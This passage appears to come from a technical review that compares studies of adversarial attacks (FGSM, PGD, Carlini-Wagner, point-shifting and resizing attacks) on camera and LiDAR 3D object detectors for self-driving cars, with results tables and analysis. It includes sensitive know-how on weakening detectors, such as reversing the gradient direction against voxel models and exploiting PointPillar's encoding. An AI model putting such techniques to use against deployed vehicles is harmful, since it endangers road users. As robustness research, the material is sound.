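When the attacks targeted class labels, DETR3D's mAP was 44 per cent higher under Carlini-Wagner than under FGSM, but FCOS3D's was a third lower. Only PGD-Det had similar scores under both. When the attacks targeted box positions, Carlini-Wagner was stronger than FGSM on all four detectors.

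The results do not show how much the extra steps contributed, because the Carlini-Wagner attack may have changed the images less than FGSM did. It looks for a small change instead of using a fixed budget, and the paper gives neither the size of the final changes nor the number of steps. The settings matter greatly, since Li and colleagues used an iterative attack based on the same method and reduced PGD-Det's mAP to 0.027, far below the 0.0924 here.

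### Are BEV detectors more robust or less?

Xie and colleagues find BEV detectors more robust to position attacks, while Zhu and colleagues find them more vulnerable to adversarial attacks in general. Neither study found BEV detectors more robust when the attack targeted class labels or the whole training loss, so *SABER* is too broad when it says that early studies of pixel and patch attacks found that BEV generally improves robustness.

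Xie and colleagues' clearest comparison uses four detectors with similar scores on clean data and the same type of image network, ResNet101. The table shows the averages over the PGD runs.

| Detector | Design | mAP, class attack | mAP, position attack | NDS, class attack | NDS, position attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Single image | 0.0861 | 0.0524 | 0.1536 | 0.1103 |
| PGD-Det | Single image | 0.0947 | 0.0694 | 0.1696 | 0.1105 |
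| BEVDet | BEV | 0.0559 | 0.1063 | 0.1121 | 0.1406 |
| BEVDepth | BEV | 0.0726 | 0.1455 | 0.1436 | 0.1691 |

Under the class attack, both BEV detectors scored lower than both single-image detectors, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues. The order reversed when the loss was changed to attack position, with the same detectors, scenes and budget, and BEVDepth's NDS was 53 per cent higher than PGD-Det's.

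The reversal also appears with FGSM, which takes only one step, so averaging over different numbers of PGD steps can't be the cause. Under FGSM, BEVDet had a lower mAP than FCOS3D and PGD-Det when the attack targeted class labels, but a higher one when it targeted box positions.

The two studies' attacks also treat empty space differently. Zhu and colleagues raise the full training loss, which normally includes a penalty for detections where there is no object. In one BEVFormer example, PGD10 created strong responses and many false boxes in empty parts of the BEV map. They attribute the vulnerability of BEV detectors to this extra space for errors. Xie and colleagues score only predictions that match real objects, so their attacks don't target this weakness directly. BEVDet and BEVDepth also did worse under Xie and colleagues' class attack, so it can't be the only weakness.

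The choice of models explains less of the disagreement. The two studies label DETR3D differently, but they give the same labels to BEVDet, BEVDepth and FCOS3D, the detectors they mainly disagree about. Both also found DETR3D more robust than BEVFormer under most attacks on pixels. In the PGD averages, DETR3D had a higher mAP than the full-size BEVFormer under both class and position attacks.

Model size does not explain the difference either. Xie and colleagues also tested smaller versions of BEVDet and BEVDepth, with 48 and 53 million parameters, the sizes Zhu and colleagues used. These still beat both single-image detectors under the position attack, with average mAPs of 0.0932 and 0.1301. Training may have helped somewhat, since their BEVDet and BEVDepth models used a method that shows rare classes more often, while FCOS3D and PGD-Det did not. But that method raised DETR3D's average mAP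 under the position attack by only 6 per cent, whereas BEVDepth's average was more than twice PGD-Det's.

Using earlier frames may also affect the results. When Xie and colleagues attacked every frame, BEVFormer's average NDS over all white-box attacks was 0.1445 with its memory of earlier frames and 0.1585 without it. When they attacked only the current frame, adding a clean earlier frame raised the smaller BEVDepth's score from 0.1493 to 0.2144. A BEV detector with memory can therefore look more or less robust depending on which frames the attacker can change. The four detectors in the table use no earlier frames, so memory can't explain the reversal between class and position attacks.

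The budgets differ too, but Zhu and colleagues found BEVDet and BEVDepth less robust than FCOS3D at every budget from 0.1 to 8 levels. The loss therefore explains most of the disagreement. BEVDet and BEVDepth keep boxes in place better than single-image detectors, but their class labels are easier to change. Running the position attack in Zhu and colleagues' setup, with a fixed budget and the full validation set, would test this explanation directly.

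## Experiments on LiDAR point clouds

An attack on a point cloud has to move the points, because their positions are the data, whereas a camera attack makes pixels brighter or darker without moving them. Moving points changes how the attacker measures the perturbation budget and calculates the step, and for many detectors it makes the gradient unreliable. The fullest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran one single-step and two iterative attacks on eight detectors.

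### From pixel levels to centimetres

The budget ε limits how far each point can move in a straight line, so the single-step attack is FGM, which moves every point the full ε along its own gradient. If a point's gradient is (0.3, 0.4, 0) and ε is 10 cm, the point moves 6 cm along the first axis and 8 cm along the second. FGSM's sign step would move it 10 cm along each of these axes, or about 14 cm in total, which exceeds the limit.

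The paper's formula divides the gradient by its length but does not specify whether this is the length of each point's gradient or of the whole cloud's. Under the second reading, a 10 cm step would be spread over the roughly 120,000 points of a KITTI frame, moving a typical point by 0.3 mm. Such small shifts are unlikely to have caused the measured drop in detection performance, so the first reading is more plausible.

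The iterative attacks, MI-FGM and PGD, take 40 steps of ε/30, which add up to 1.33 times the budget. As the researchers describe it, PGD differs from MI-FGM mainly in its random start. All the attacks include a penalty for moving points far from their original positions. The penalty doesn't affect FGM, because no point has moved before its only step, but it can limit the later steps of an iterative attack. The paper doesn't give the penalty's weight, so its effect on the comparison is unknown.

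### When a point leaves its cell

SECOND, Voxel-RCNN, Part-A² and PDV usually start from the average of the points in each voxel. (PDV also uses the number of points in each proposed box.) Every point in a voxel has the same weight in this average, so all of them have the same gradient and FGM moves them together. This doesn't weaken the attack as long as the points stay in their voxel, because the network's input is only the average, and moving every point by ε in the same direction moves the average by ε, the maximum allowed. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count it as a weakness, because the attack can't shift each point separately.

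A more serious problem is that points often leave their voxel. SECOND's voxels on KITTI measure 5 × 5 × 10 cm. If the points are spread evenly across a voxel, a 1 cm shift along one of the short sides moves a fifth of them into the next voxel, and a 5 cm shift moves all of them. The detector then sorts the points into voxels again (re-voxelisation), which changes the voxels' averages and puts points in some voxels that were empty.

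The gradient describes how the loss changes as the averages shift slightly within the existing voxels. It does not capture the jump in loss that may occur when a point crosses a voxel boundary. SECOND also uses the grid location of each occupied voxel. That location changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient.

### Three versions of the attack on SECOND

Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by running three versions of each attack on SECOND. In the first, every point stayed assigned to its original voxel and only the averages changed. In the second, the detector reassigned the moved points to voxels, as it would in real use. The third also reassigned the points, but moved each one opposite to the direction that should raise the loss. The table gives the mAP ratio on KITTI, in per cent.

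| Attack | Re-voxelisation | Direction | 1 cm | 5 cm | 7 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | No | Normal | 99.54 | 99.19 | 98.62 | 98.44 |
| FGM | Yes | Normal | 100.50 | 103.09 | 99.82 | 91.58 |
| FGM | Yes | Reversed | 98.07 | 94.15 | 91.35 | 83.03 |
| MI-FGM | No | Normal | 99.54 | 99.21 | 98.63 | 98.40 |
| MI-FGM | Yes | Normal | 100.53 | 102.48 | 100.73 | 92.00 |
| MI-FGM | Yes | Reversed | 98.00 | 94.25 | 91.81 | 82.40 |
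| PGD | No | Normal | 99.60 | 99.35 | 99.20 | 98.63 |
| PGD | Yes | Normal | 101.26 | 101.78 | 103.19 | 93.77 |
| PGD | Yes | Reversed | 97.67 | 91.95 | 85.74 | 70.80 |

Without re-voxelisation, none of the attacks removed more than 1.6 per cent of SECOND's mAP, probably because the occupied voxels were still in the right places. This test is artificial, since a detector has to voxelise whatever cloud it receives, but it suggests that SECOND depends very little on the exact voxel averages, which are the only thing the gradient covers.

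With re-voxelisation and the normal direction, the attacks often improved detection. PGD with a 7 cm budget raised mAP by about 3 per cent. The researchers suggest that the new sorting breaks up the pattern the attack created. That could explain why the attack fails, but it doesn't explain why moving the points the other way does more damage.

Reversing the step did more damage at every budget in the table, for all three attacks, although under the first-order approximation it should lower the loss and so help the detector. If the gradient contained no information, both directions would do about the same damage. The gradient therefore does carry information about SECOND's errors, but its sign is wrong once the points change voxels. The researchers found the reversal by trial, without a theory that predicts it.

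The two FGM results also help estimate how much the direction matters. In a second-order approximation, the linear effects of opposite steps cancel, so the average of the two results reflects the damage that doesn't depend on which way the points move. The average ratio is 98.6 per cent at 5 cm and 87.3 per cent at 10 cm, and each direction lies about 4.5 points from the average at 5 cm and 4.3 points at 10 cm. Most of the damage from the reversed step at 10 cm may therefore come from the distance the points travel. This estimate is rough because mAP doesn't follow the loss exactly.

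Voxel size determines which direction works. The next table gives SECOND's mAP ratio at 10 cm for four voxel sizes, all with re-voxelisation.

| Voxel size (cm) | FGM, normal | PGD, normal | FGM, reversed | PGD, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 × 10 | 91.58 | 93.77 | 83.03 | 70.80 |
| 10 × 10 × 20 | 105.73 | 101.10 | 83.79 | 74.23 |
| 16 × 16 × 40 | 94.32 | 93.61 | 96.84 | 97.37 |
| 20 × 20 × 40 | 88.64 | 89.55 | 103.23 | 101.78 |

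With the largest voxels, the normal direction harms detection and the reversed direction improves it, which again agrees with the theory. A 10 cm shift along one of the 20 cm sides leaves about half the points in their original voxels, so the gradient still partly describes the effect of the shift. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the normal attack gets stronger as voxels grow, although the second row is an exception. Even with the largest voxels, the attack is weak, removing at most 11 per cent of mAP, and one step does slightly more damage than 40.

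In their remaining tests, the researchers kept each detector's default voxel size and reversed the attack direction for voxel detectors. Their FGM and PGD attacks therefore move points one way on SECOND and the opposite way on PointRCNN, which reads the raw points. They report similar behaviour for Voxel-RCNN and Part-A² but don't list every detector for which they reversed the direction.

### One step against forty

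The table gives the mAP of all eight detectors on KITTI with a budget of 10 cm. The last column is calculated from these scores and uses whichever iterative attack lowered mAP more.

| Detector | Clean | FGM | MI-FGM | PGD | Share of iterative damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 | 57.82 | 57.38 | 49.30 | 58% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 | 67.21 | 68.56 | 59.67 | 49% |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 67.10 | 67.96 | 56.22 | 42% |
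| PDV | 75.91 | 45.05 | 37.14 | 46.77 | 80% |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 51.24 | 32.68 | 35.37 | 52% |
| PointPillar | 67.22 | 40.51 | 26.58 | 4.90 | 43% |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 42.21 | 15.92 | 13.63 | 51% |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 32.97 | 12.90 | 10.49 | 64% |

On most detectors, one step does between two fifths and two thirds of the damage that 40 steps do. FGM ranks the detectors in nearly the same order as PGD, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places, but it badly underestimates how far the weak ones can fall. PointPillar keeps 60 per cent of its mAP under FGM and 7 per cent under PGD. (One sentence in the paper gives the second ratio as 72.82 per cent, a misprint for 7.28.)

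PointPillar, 3DSSD and PointRCNN lose enough mAP at every budget to show how the share changes with distance:

| Detector | 0.5 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm | 7 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 105 | 86 | 67 | 54 | 48 | 43 |
| 3DSSD | 78 | 66 | 62 | 48 | 49 | 51 |
| PointRCNN | 69 | 87 | 66 | 56 | 60 | 64 |

PointPillar fits the pattern expected from curvature. At 0.5 cm, FGM's single step did slightly more damage than either iterative attack, but its share of their damage then fell steadily as the budget grew. Between 5 and 10 cm, FGM lowered PointPillar's mAP by only another 2 points, while PGD lowered it from 22.09 to 4.90. For the two detectors that process raw points, the share stopped falling at about 5 cm, partly because the iterative attacks had already removed most of the mAP while FGM's damage was still growing. None of the eight detectors recovered at large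 budgets, as four of the camera and fusion detectors did under FGSM.

On SECOND, Voxel-RCNN and Part-A², the number of steps made little difference. MI-FGM used 40 steps and left almost the same mAP as FGM, but PGD removed another 8 to 11 points. PGD differs from MI-FGM mainly in its random start, which may explain the gap. The random start moves the points of a voxel in different directions, which gradient steps can't do because those points share a gradient. On Waymo, however, PGD clearly outperformed MI-FGM on only one of these three detectors, SECOND. Adding the same random start to FGM would be a simple way to test this explanation.

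The PDV results show why relying on one iterative attack can be misleading. At 10 cm, PGD did slightly less damage to PDV than FGM, while MI-FGM did much more. PDV kept 62 per cent of its mAP under PGD but only 49 per cent under MI-FGM, so it would keep at most 49 per cent under the strongest possible attack at that distance. PDV also had the best clean score of the eight detectors, so a high score on clean data did not guarantee robustness.

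The detectors rank in a similar order on Waymo. Zhang and colleagues report that detectors are more robust there and attribute this to the denser point clouds. PDV, for example, kept 84 per cent of its mAP under PGD at 10 cm, compared with 62 per cent on KITTI. But the three weakest detectors kept slightly less on Waymo than on KITTI, with PointPillar at 5 per cent compared with 7, 3DSSD at 16 compared with 19, and PointRCNN at 12 compared with 14. Denser point clouds may therefore help some designs, but these results don't show that they help in general.

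### Why PointPillar fails

PointPillar is weak against the attack, even though it sorts points into columns and so might be expected to resist it as SECOND does. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether column size explains this weakness. They varied the width from 8 to 20 cm, and at every width PGD with a 10 cm budget left less than 8 per cent of the mAP.

The next experiment varied the information the detector receives about each point. PointPillar uses the point's position, its reflection strength, and its distances from the average of the points in its column and from the column's centre. The table gives the mAP ratio under PGD for different combinations of this information.

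| Information about each point | 5 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Position and reflection only | 83.77 | 64.25 |
| With distance from the column's average | 49.65 | 25.24 |
| With distance from the column's centre | 36.50 | 11.59 |
| With both distances | 32.86 | 7.28 |

Without the two distances, PointPillar was nearly as robust as SECOND. The researchers conclude that PointPillar's encoding causes the weakness. This is plausible because in a column 16 cm wide, the offset from the centre along either side ranges only from −8 to +8 cm. A shift of a few centimetres changes that offset by a large fraction of its range but hardly changes a coordinate of 30 m.

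The experiment does not rule out that removing the distances made the gradient less useful to the attacker, as with SECOND, without making the detector much more robust to other attacks. The paper reports only ratios for these variants, so it is unclear how much clean accuracy they lose.

In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with their own software. Their tool queries a detector for its outputs and gradients over a network connection, so testers don't have to rebuild the detector inside the tool. They used 40-step PGD with a random start and steps of ε/30, on KITTI and on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. They did not test a single-step attack on detectors. The table compares the mAP ratios.

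| Test | SECOND, 5 cm | SECOND, 7 cm | SECOND, 10 cm | PointPillar, 5 cm | PointPillar, 7 cm | PointPillar, 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, KITTI | 91.95 | 85.74 | 70.80 | 32.86 | 18.83 | 7.28 |
| Gkillas and colleagues, KITTI | 90.91 | 83.10 | 65.48 | 33.02 | 19.56 | 10.59 |
| Gkillas and colleagues, CARLA | 89.06 | 82.80 | 73.21 | 22.82 | 13.87 | 3.46 |

The KITTI results agree closely, but it is unclear which attack direction Gkillas and colleagues used on SECOND. They describe an attack that raises the loss and never mention reversing it, yet their results match the earlier study's reversed attack rather than its normal one, which left 93.77 per cent at 10 cm. Either they reversed the direction without reporting it, or the normal direction worked in their software. If the normal direction worked, the need for a reversal may depend on how the first team implemented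 re-voxelisation. Running both directions in the newer tool would settle this.

A third study found the opposite ranking of columns and voxels. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attacked two detectors of each kind on nuScenes and Waymo. Their attack shifts points to lower a score that combines class confidence with the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The table gives the percentage of its AP for cars that each detector lost.

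| Detector | Grid | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | Columns | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| PillarNeSt | Columns | 20.2 | 18.6 |
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 65.5 | 91.0 |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 38.9 | 88.5 |

Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that combining the points of a whole column makes a detector less sensitive to small shifts. PointPillar is the only detector that both their study and that of Zhang and colleagues tested, and its results differ widely between the two. The order is also reversed for attacks that add points. PointPillar lost 85.4 per cent of its AP for cars on nuScenes in the newer study, but only about 10 per cent of its mAP on KITTI in the older one.

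The two studies use different datasets, attacks and training, so their disagreement has no single explanation. Chandorkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can work better against some designs than others, and they chose theirs partly because it works well against voxels. PGD on the detection loss seems particularly effective against PointPillar. Neither study therefore shows which kind of grid is safer in general.

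Their results also cast doubt on whether denser point clouds protect detectors from attack. The two voxel detectors lost more AP for cars on Waymo than on nuScenes, even though Waymo's clouds are denser.

### Are FGSM and PGD the wrong tests for LiDAR?

Chandorkar and colleagues left FGSM and PGD out of their study. They argue that these attacks don't account for sparse data, sensor physics, or processing steps that have no gradient, such as sorting points into voxels. In their view, the detector's encoding often filters out the noise these attacks produce.

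The tests on SECOND support the point about voxels. An evaluator who followed the normal gradient would have concluded that SECOND was almost immune. Even the results of the reversed attack understate SECOND's vulnerability, since perturbations computed on PointRCNN damaged it more than those computed from its own gradient. But the claim about filtering is too broad, because PointPillar also sorts its points and PGD removed nearly all of its mAP. PointRCNN and 3DSSD, which have no voxels, kept less than a fifth of theirs under PGD.

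A high score under FGM or PGD is therefore only weak evidence that a voxel detector is robust, though a low score is strong evidence of a weakness. Comparisons between designs require the same caution. Zhang and colleagues found that most voxel detectors scored higher than detectors that read raw points, but they acknowledge that the attack's difficulties with voxels may explain part of the difference.

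Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, raise a different objection. When an optimised attack succeeds, they argue, one can't tell whether the detector is weak or the attack is unusually strong. They therefore tested six detectors on KITTI with fixed levels of disturbance that need no gradient, changing a quarter or half of the points on each detected object:

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
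| 1 | Move random points in random directions |
| 2 | Move random points towards the centre of the object's box |
| 3 | Move the outermost points towards the centre |
| 4 | Add or remove random points |
| 5 | Add or remove points at the object's outer edge |

Level 1 had no significant effect on any detector. When the researchers changed half the points, the mAP ratio was about 75 per cent at level 2 and below 50 per cent at level 5. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to keep the most mAP from level 2 onwards. Under PGD, however, PointRCNN was among the weakest detectors. PointRCNN reads the points directly, so its gradient may guide an attacker much better than SECOND's does.

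At levels 2 and 3, only the centre of the box limits how far a point can move, so a point at the front of a 4 m car could move almost 2 m. The test shows how detectors respond to damaged shapes. Finding the worst change within a few centimetres still requires a test with a small perturbation budget.

In *ScAR*, Lu and Radha (2023) call FGSM and PGD "often deficient" compared with attacks designed for a specific task, and object that both attacks need full access to the model. Their alternative resizes whole objects. The strongest version tries several sizes on the detector and picks the smallest change that makes it fail. It lowered SECOND's AP on KITTI from 74.97 to 19.42, PointPillar's from 73.76 to 26.81 and Part-A²'s from 76.86 to 25.69.

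The scoring rule explains part of this success. If the attacker shrinks a car to 80 per cent of its size in every direction and the detector still draws a normal car-sized box around the same centre, the boxes overlap by 0.8³, or 0.51. This fails the threshold of 0.7 even though the detector found the car. At 90 per cent, the overlap is 0.73, which passes. In the simplest version of the attack, which resizes every object by the same amount, the share of objects that SECOND found fell from 60.54 per cent at the smaller change to 17.45 per cent at the larger one. Shrinking a 4 m car by 20 per cent also moves each end by 40 cm, four times the largest budget in the PGD tests. The attack therefore shows that detection depends on familiar sizes, but it can't show that PGD is weaker at an equal budget.

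Other attacks do not need gradients when they run. In *Sensors* in 2025, Abraha and colleagues described a convolutional network that generates the perturbations. Chandorkar and colleagues class it as gradient-free, although it still uses knowledge of the detector. LiDAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful changes and needs only the detector's outputs. In tests by Gkillas and colleagues, it lowered SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.43 to 52.51 with 20 added points and up to 1,000 queries per object. When Chandorkar and colleagues tried LiDAttack on their four detectors, the losses rarely exceeded 2.6 per cent.

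In both studies, attacks with full access to the detector did the most damage. An attack that needs less access can be more realistic, but it is a weaker test of the worst case. The mixed results for LiDAttack also show that avoiding gradients doesn't make an attack more reliable across detectors and datasets.

### What the attacks leave out of the physical world

Zhang and colleagues argue that points can plausibly shift even without an attacker. LiDARs make small errors in distance and angle, rain and snow scatter the laser pulses, and the vehicle's own motion distorts the scan. These effects move points, but the direction of each shift isn't chosen to raise a detector's loss.

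Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari tested random shifts of up to 1 per cent of the box's diagonal, or about 4.6 cm for a box measuring 4 × 1.6 × 1.5 m. That is close to the 5 cm budget at which PGD left PointPillar with only a third of its mAP, yet the random shifts had no significant effect on PointPillar or the other five detectors. The comparison is not exact, because the random shifts moved at most half the points on an object, but it suggests that PGD results should not be used to predict performance with ordinary sensor noise.

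A LiDAR calculates a point's position from the direction of a laser beam and the distance to the surface that reflects it. A deliberate attacker can change the measured distance by delaying or imitating the returning pulse, but FGM and PGD may also move a point sideways. At 30 m, a 10 cm sideways shift requires an error of about 0.19 degrees in the beam's recorded direction. Neither attack prevents a point from moving behind another object or out of the sensor's scan pattern.

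The number of points is another difficulty. FGM and PGD can shift the whole cloud at once, but Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari cite work in which attackers could use additional laser beams to fake 6,000 points, about 5 per cent of an average KITTI frame. An attacker who could alter the data between the sensor and the detector would avoid these optical problems but, as with camera images, would have to calculate the changes in real time.

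## Measurements that explain why one step does so much damage

Linearity and high dimension help explain why a single step can raise a loss, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a lower mAP. To explain FGSM's effect on a 3D object detector, we also need to know how the step affects many boxes at once, how the scoring rules treat the changed boxes, and where in the network the errors arise. Researchers have published scores under both FGSM and random noise for several 3D detectors. There is less evidence on the other possible causes, and some of it comes from 2D detectors.

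### One gradient for all objects and for empty space

A detector's training loss is a sum of terms. Some measure errors in the predicted class and box of each real object, and others usually penalise detections where there is no object. FGSM changes each pixel value in the direction that raises the sum.

If only one term of the loss depends on a pixel value, FGSM's change to that value raises the term as much as an attack on it alone would. An l∞ limit applies to each value separately, so attacking twenty objects in separate parts of an image needs no larger limit than attacking one. Terms can conflict only when they depend on the same pixels. Suppose that raising a value by one level adds 0.5 to a car's loss and subtracts 0.2 from the loss of a pedestrian beside it. FGSM raises the value because the total loss increases, although this slightly helps the detector find the pedestrian.

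Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, separately attacked each part of the loss of YOLOv4, a detector that draws 2D boxes on an image. The loss has parts for box position, class and objectness, which is the network's confidence that a box contains any object. Raising the objectness loss lowers the scores of real objects and raises those of empty places. The table shows how many mAP points YOLOv4 lost on KITTI, from a clean mAP of 80.10. PGD10 took steps of one pixel level.

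| Loss attacked | FGSM, ε = 2 | PGD10, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 8 | PGD10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.98 | 1.22 | 10.44 | 10.66 |
| Class | 0.97 | 0.87 | 9.65 | 9.59 |
| Objectness | 10.49 | 42.64 | 27.31 | 55.83 |
| Sum of all three | 8.42 | 42.44 | 22.04 | 55.48 |

With one step, attacking objectness alone did more damage than attacking the sum of all three terms, so the other two terms seem to have moved some pixels in less harmful directions. With ten steps, the difference almost disappeared. At these two budgets, ten steps did slightly more damage than one when attacking position, slightly less when attacking class, and two to four times as much when attacking objectness. PGD10's advantage on this detector therefore came almost entirely from objectness.

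These results apply only partly to 3D detectors. FGSM on the full loss at ε = 8 removed 28 per cent of YOLOv4's mAP, compared with 53 to 88 per cent for the five camera-only detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that a 2D box doesn't need a correct depth.

The class loss also plays a different role in 3D detectors than in YOLOv4. When Xie and colleagues used FGSM on class labels alone, with a loss that ignored empty space, BEVDet's mAP fell to about 6 out of 100, so an attack can severely damage a 3D detector without a loss term for empty space. Some 3D detectors, such as DETR3D, have no separate objectness score, and class confidence also determines how high a box ranks. Attacking class labels can then have an effect that required an objectness attack on YOLOv4.

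The effect of the shared gradient could be tested directly by attacking one object at a time and comparing the result with a joint attack at the same budget. Neither camera study reports such a test.

### How small changes in confidence reduce average precision

Average precision depends on the order of the confidences, so small changes can have no effect or a large one. Suppose a detector finds all three cars in a scene, with confidences of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. An attack lowers each confidence by 0.10 and creates two false boxes, with confidences of 0.56 and 0.54. The table shows the average precision after each change alone and after both together. The precision at each recall level is the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one.

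| Change | Boxes from most to least confident | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | right, right, right | 1.00 |
| Lower confidences only | right, right, right | 1.00 |
| Two false boxes only | right, right, right, false, false | 1.00 |
| Both | false, false, right, right, right | 0.60 |
| Both, and one car's box moves too far | false, false, right, right, false | 0.33 |

Neither change alone lowers AP, because the correct boxes still rank first. Together they reduce it by 40 per cent, although the detector still finds every car. If the least confident of the three correct boxes also moves too far to match its car, AP falls to a third of its original value.

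If m false boxes score higher than n correct ones and the detector still finds every object, AP is n/(n + m). One false box per object halves AP, and nine per object reduce it to 0.1. The nuScenes rules discard precision below 10 per cent, so nine false boxes per object would give a score of zero there.

The scorer also ranks all boxes of a class in one list for the whole dataset, so a confident false car detection in one frame can outrank correct ones in thousands of others. If FGSM slightly raises the scores at empty locations in every frame, it can change the ranking a lot.

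AP can also hide a problem that matters to a driver. If a car's software ignores boxes with a confidence of 0.50 or less, it misses two of the three cars in the second row of the table, but AP is still 1.00.

This example shows how a modest change in the outputs could cause a large drop in mAP. How much this effect contributes in practice depends on the confidences before and after the attack, which can't be recovered from published mAP scores.

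### Adversarial and random changes

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish a model's average performance under common disturbances from its worst-case performance under small changes designed for that model. Their ImageNet-C benchmark measures average performance under 15 types of disturbance, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity.

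Zhu and colleagues applied level 3 of the benchmark's Gaussian noise to the camera images of all seven detectors. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 for pixel values between 0 and 1, according to *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) and the code in YAMLE, a software library with functions adapted from ImageNet-C. If Zhu and colleagues kept the original setting, the standard deviation is about 46 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. Before clipping to the valid range, about 86 per cent of pixel values would then change by more than 8 levels, the largest FGSM budget in the study.

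The last column below gives the FGSM budget that reduces mAP to about the same level as the noise.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Noise, about 46 levels | FGSM, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 8 | Matching FGSM budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 2.7 | 16.9 | 13.9 | None up to 8 |
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 3.4 | About 8 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 4.6 | About 8 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 12.3 | Between 0.2 and 0.5 |
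| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 16.5 | 6.3 | 6.6 | About 0.1 |
| TransFusion | 67.2 | 65.9 | 60.9 | 61.4 | Below 0.1 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 50.6 | Below 0.1 |

An adversarial change of 0.1 levels damages BEVFormer as much as random noise of about 46 levels, which is about 460 times as strong. A linear model could produce a ratio of this size if its gradient were concentrated in about 1 per cent of the pixel values. But noise of 46 levels is probably too strong for a linear approximation to hold, so the match with the linear model may be a coincidence.

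The results also give a lower limit on how much of FGSM's damage comes from the direction of the step. BEVFormer lost 20.5 points to random noise of 46 levels. If weaker noise does no more damage than stronger noise, random noise of one level would remove at most that many. FGSM at ε = 1 removed 30.7 points, so at least a third of that damage comes from the direction. The same calculation gives at least 22 per cent for DETR3D, 75 per cent for BEVFusion and 79 per cent for TransFusion. The true shares are probably much higher, since noise of one level is barely visible. For FCOS3D, BEVDet and BEVDepth, the 46-level noise did more damage than FGSM at ε = 1, so the calculation gives no lower limit.

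A better control, which needs no gradient, would add or subtract ε at random for every pixel value and run the detector again. The noise in later work is also too strong for this purpose. Zhuo and colleagues' weakest setting has a standard deviation of a tenth of the image's range, or about 25 levels for an image that runs from black to white.

### Why BEVFormer and FCOS3D respond so differently

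BEVFormer scores highest of the five camera-only detectors under noise but fourth under FGSM at ε = 1, while FCOS3D scores lowest under noise and highest under FGSM. The two tests measure different kinds of robustness. Noise of 46 levels hides fine detail, such as the outline of a distant pedestrian, so it tests how well a detector can work from what remains. A detector does well under FGSM at ε = 1, which leaves the picture looking the same, if small changes in the direction of the gradient have little effect on its output.

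Zhu and colleagues attribute the better results of DETR3D and BEVFormer under noise to their transformer blocks, which the other three camera-only detectors lack. The BEV map seems to matter little under noise, since DETR3D has no such map but scores almost the same as BEVFormer, and BEVDet has one but scores almost the same as FCOS3D.

Training is another possible cause. DETR3D and BEVFormer were trained on images with random changes in brightness, contrast and colour, and the other three detectors were not. The same two detectors also have the transformer blocks, so the scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Retraining FCOS3D with the same image changes would help separate them.

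Small changes can harm FCOS3D, despite its good result under FGSM. PGD10 at ε = 4 reduced its mAP to 2.6, about the same as the noise did with changes more than ten times as large. FGSM uses only one gradient, which is not enough to find these harmful changes.

Research on image classifiers also suggests that resistance to noise and resistance to adversarial attacks are separate properties. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on images with Gaussian noise. It became much better at handling the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but only slightly better at resisting adversarial attacks. They also found that greater resistance to attacks did not imply greater resistance to common corruptions.

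Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested 24 3D detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* and found a strong correlation between clean accuracy and robustness to ordinary disturbances. Under FGSM, however, FCOS3D is the most robust of the camera-only detectors despite a low clean score. Detectors with similar clean scores can also respond differently to the same ordinary disturbance, according to *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which covers 30 models.

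### Inside DETR3D and BEVFormer

To find where the damage arises, Zhu and colleagues compared DETR3D and BEVFormer, which both use ResNet101 to extract image features. They ran PGD10 at ε = 1 on 200 samples and measured how much the features changed. The normalised mean square error was 4.75 (standard deviation 0.29) for DETR3D and 4.80 (standard deviation 0.27) for BEVFormer, a negligible difference.

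This measure normally divides the mean squared change by the mean square of the clean features. If the researchers used that definition, the typical change was about 2.2 times as large as the features. A change of one level is less than 1 per cent of a typical pixel value of 128, so the network would have amplified the relative change almost 300 times before the stages that build boxes.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the difference in robustness between the two detectors must come from later stages, which for BEVFormer means the BEV map. Their only evidence about that map is the example in which PGD10 produced false boxes in its empty areas.

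The feature measurements support this conclusion only weakly. Under the attack used for these measurements, the two detectors had almost the same mAP, so there was little difference to explain, although their NDS still differed by about 4 points. Feature changes of the same size can also have different effects, because the later stages may respond strongly to some and ignore others.

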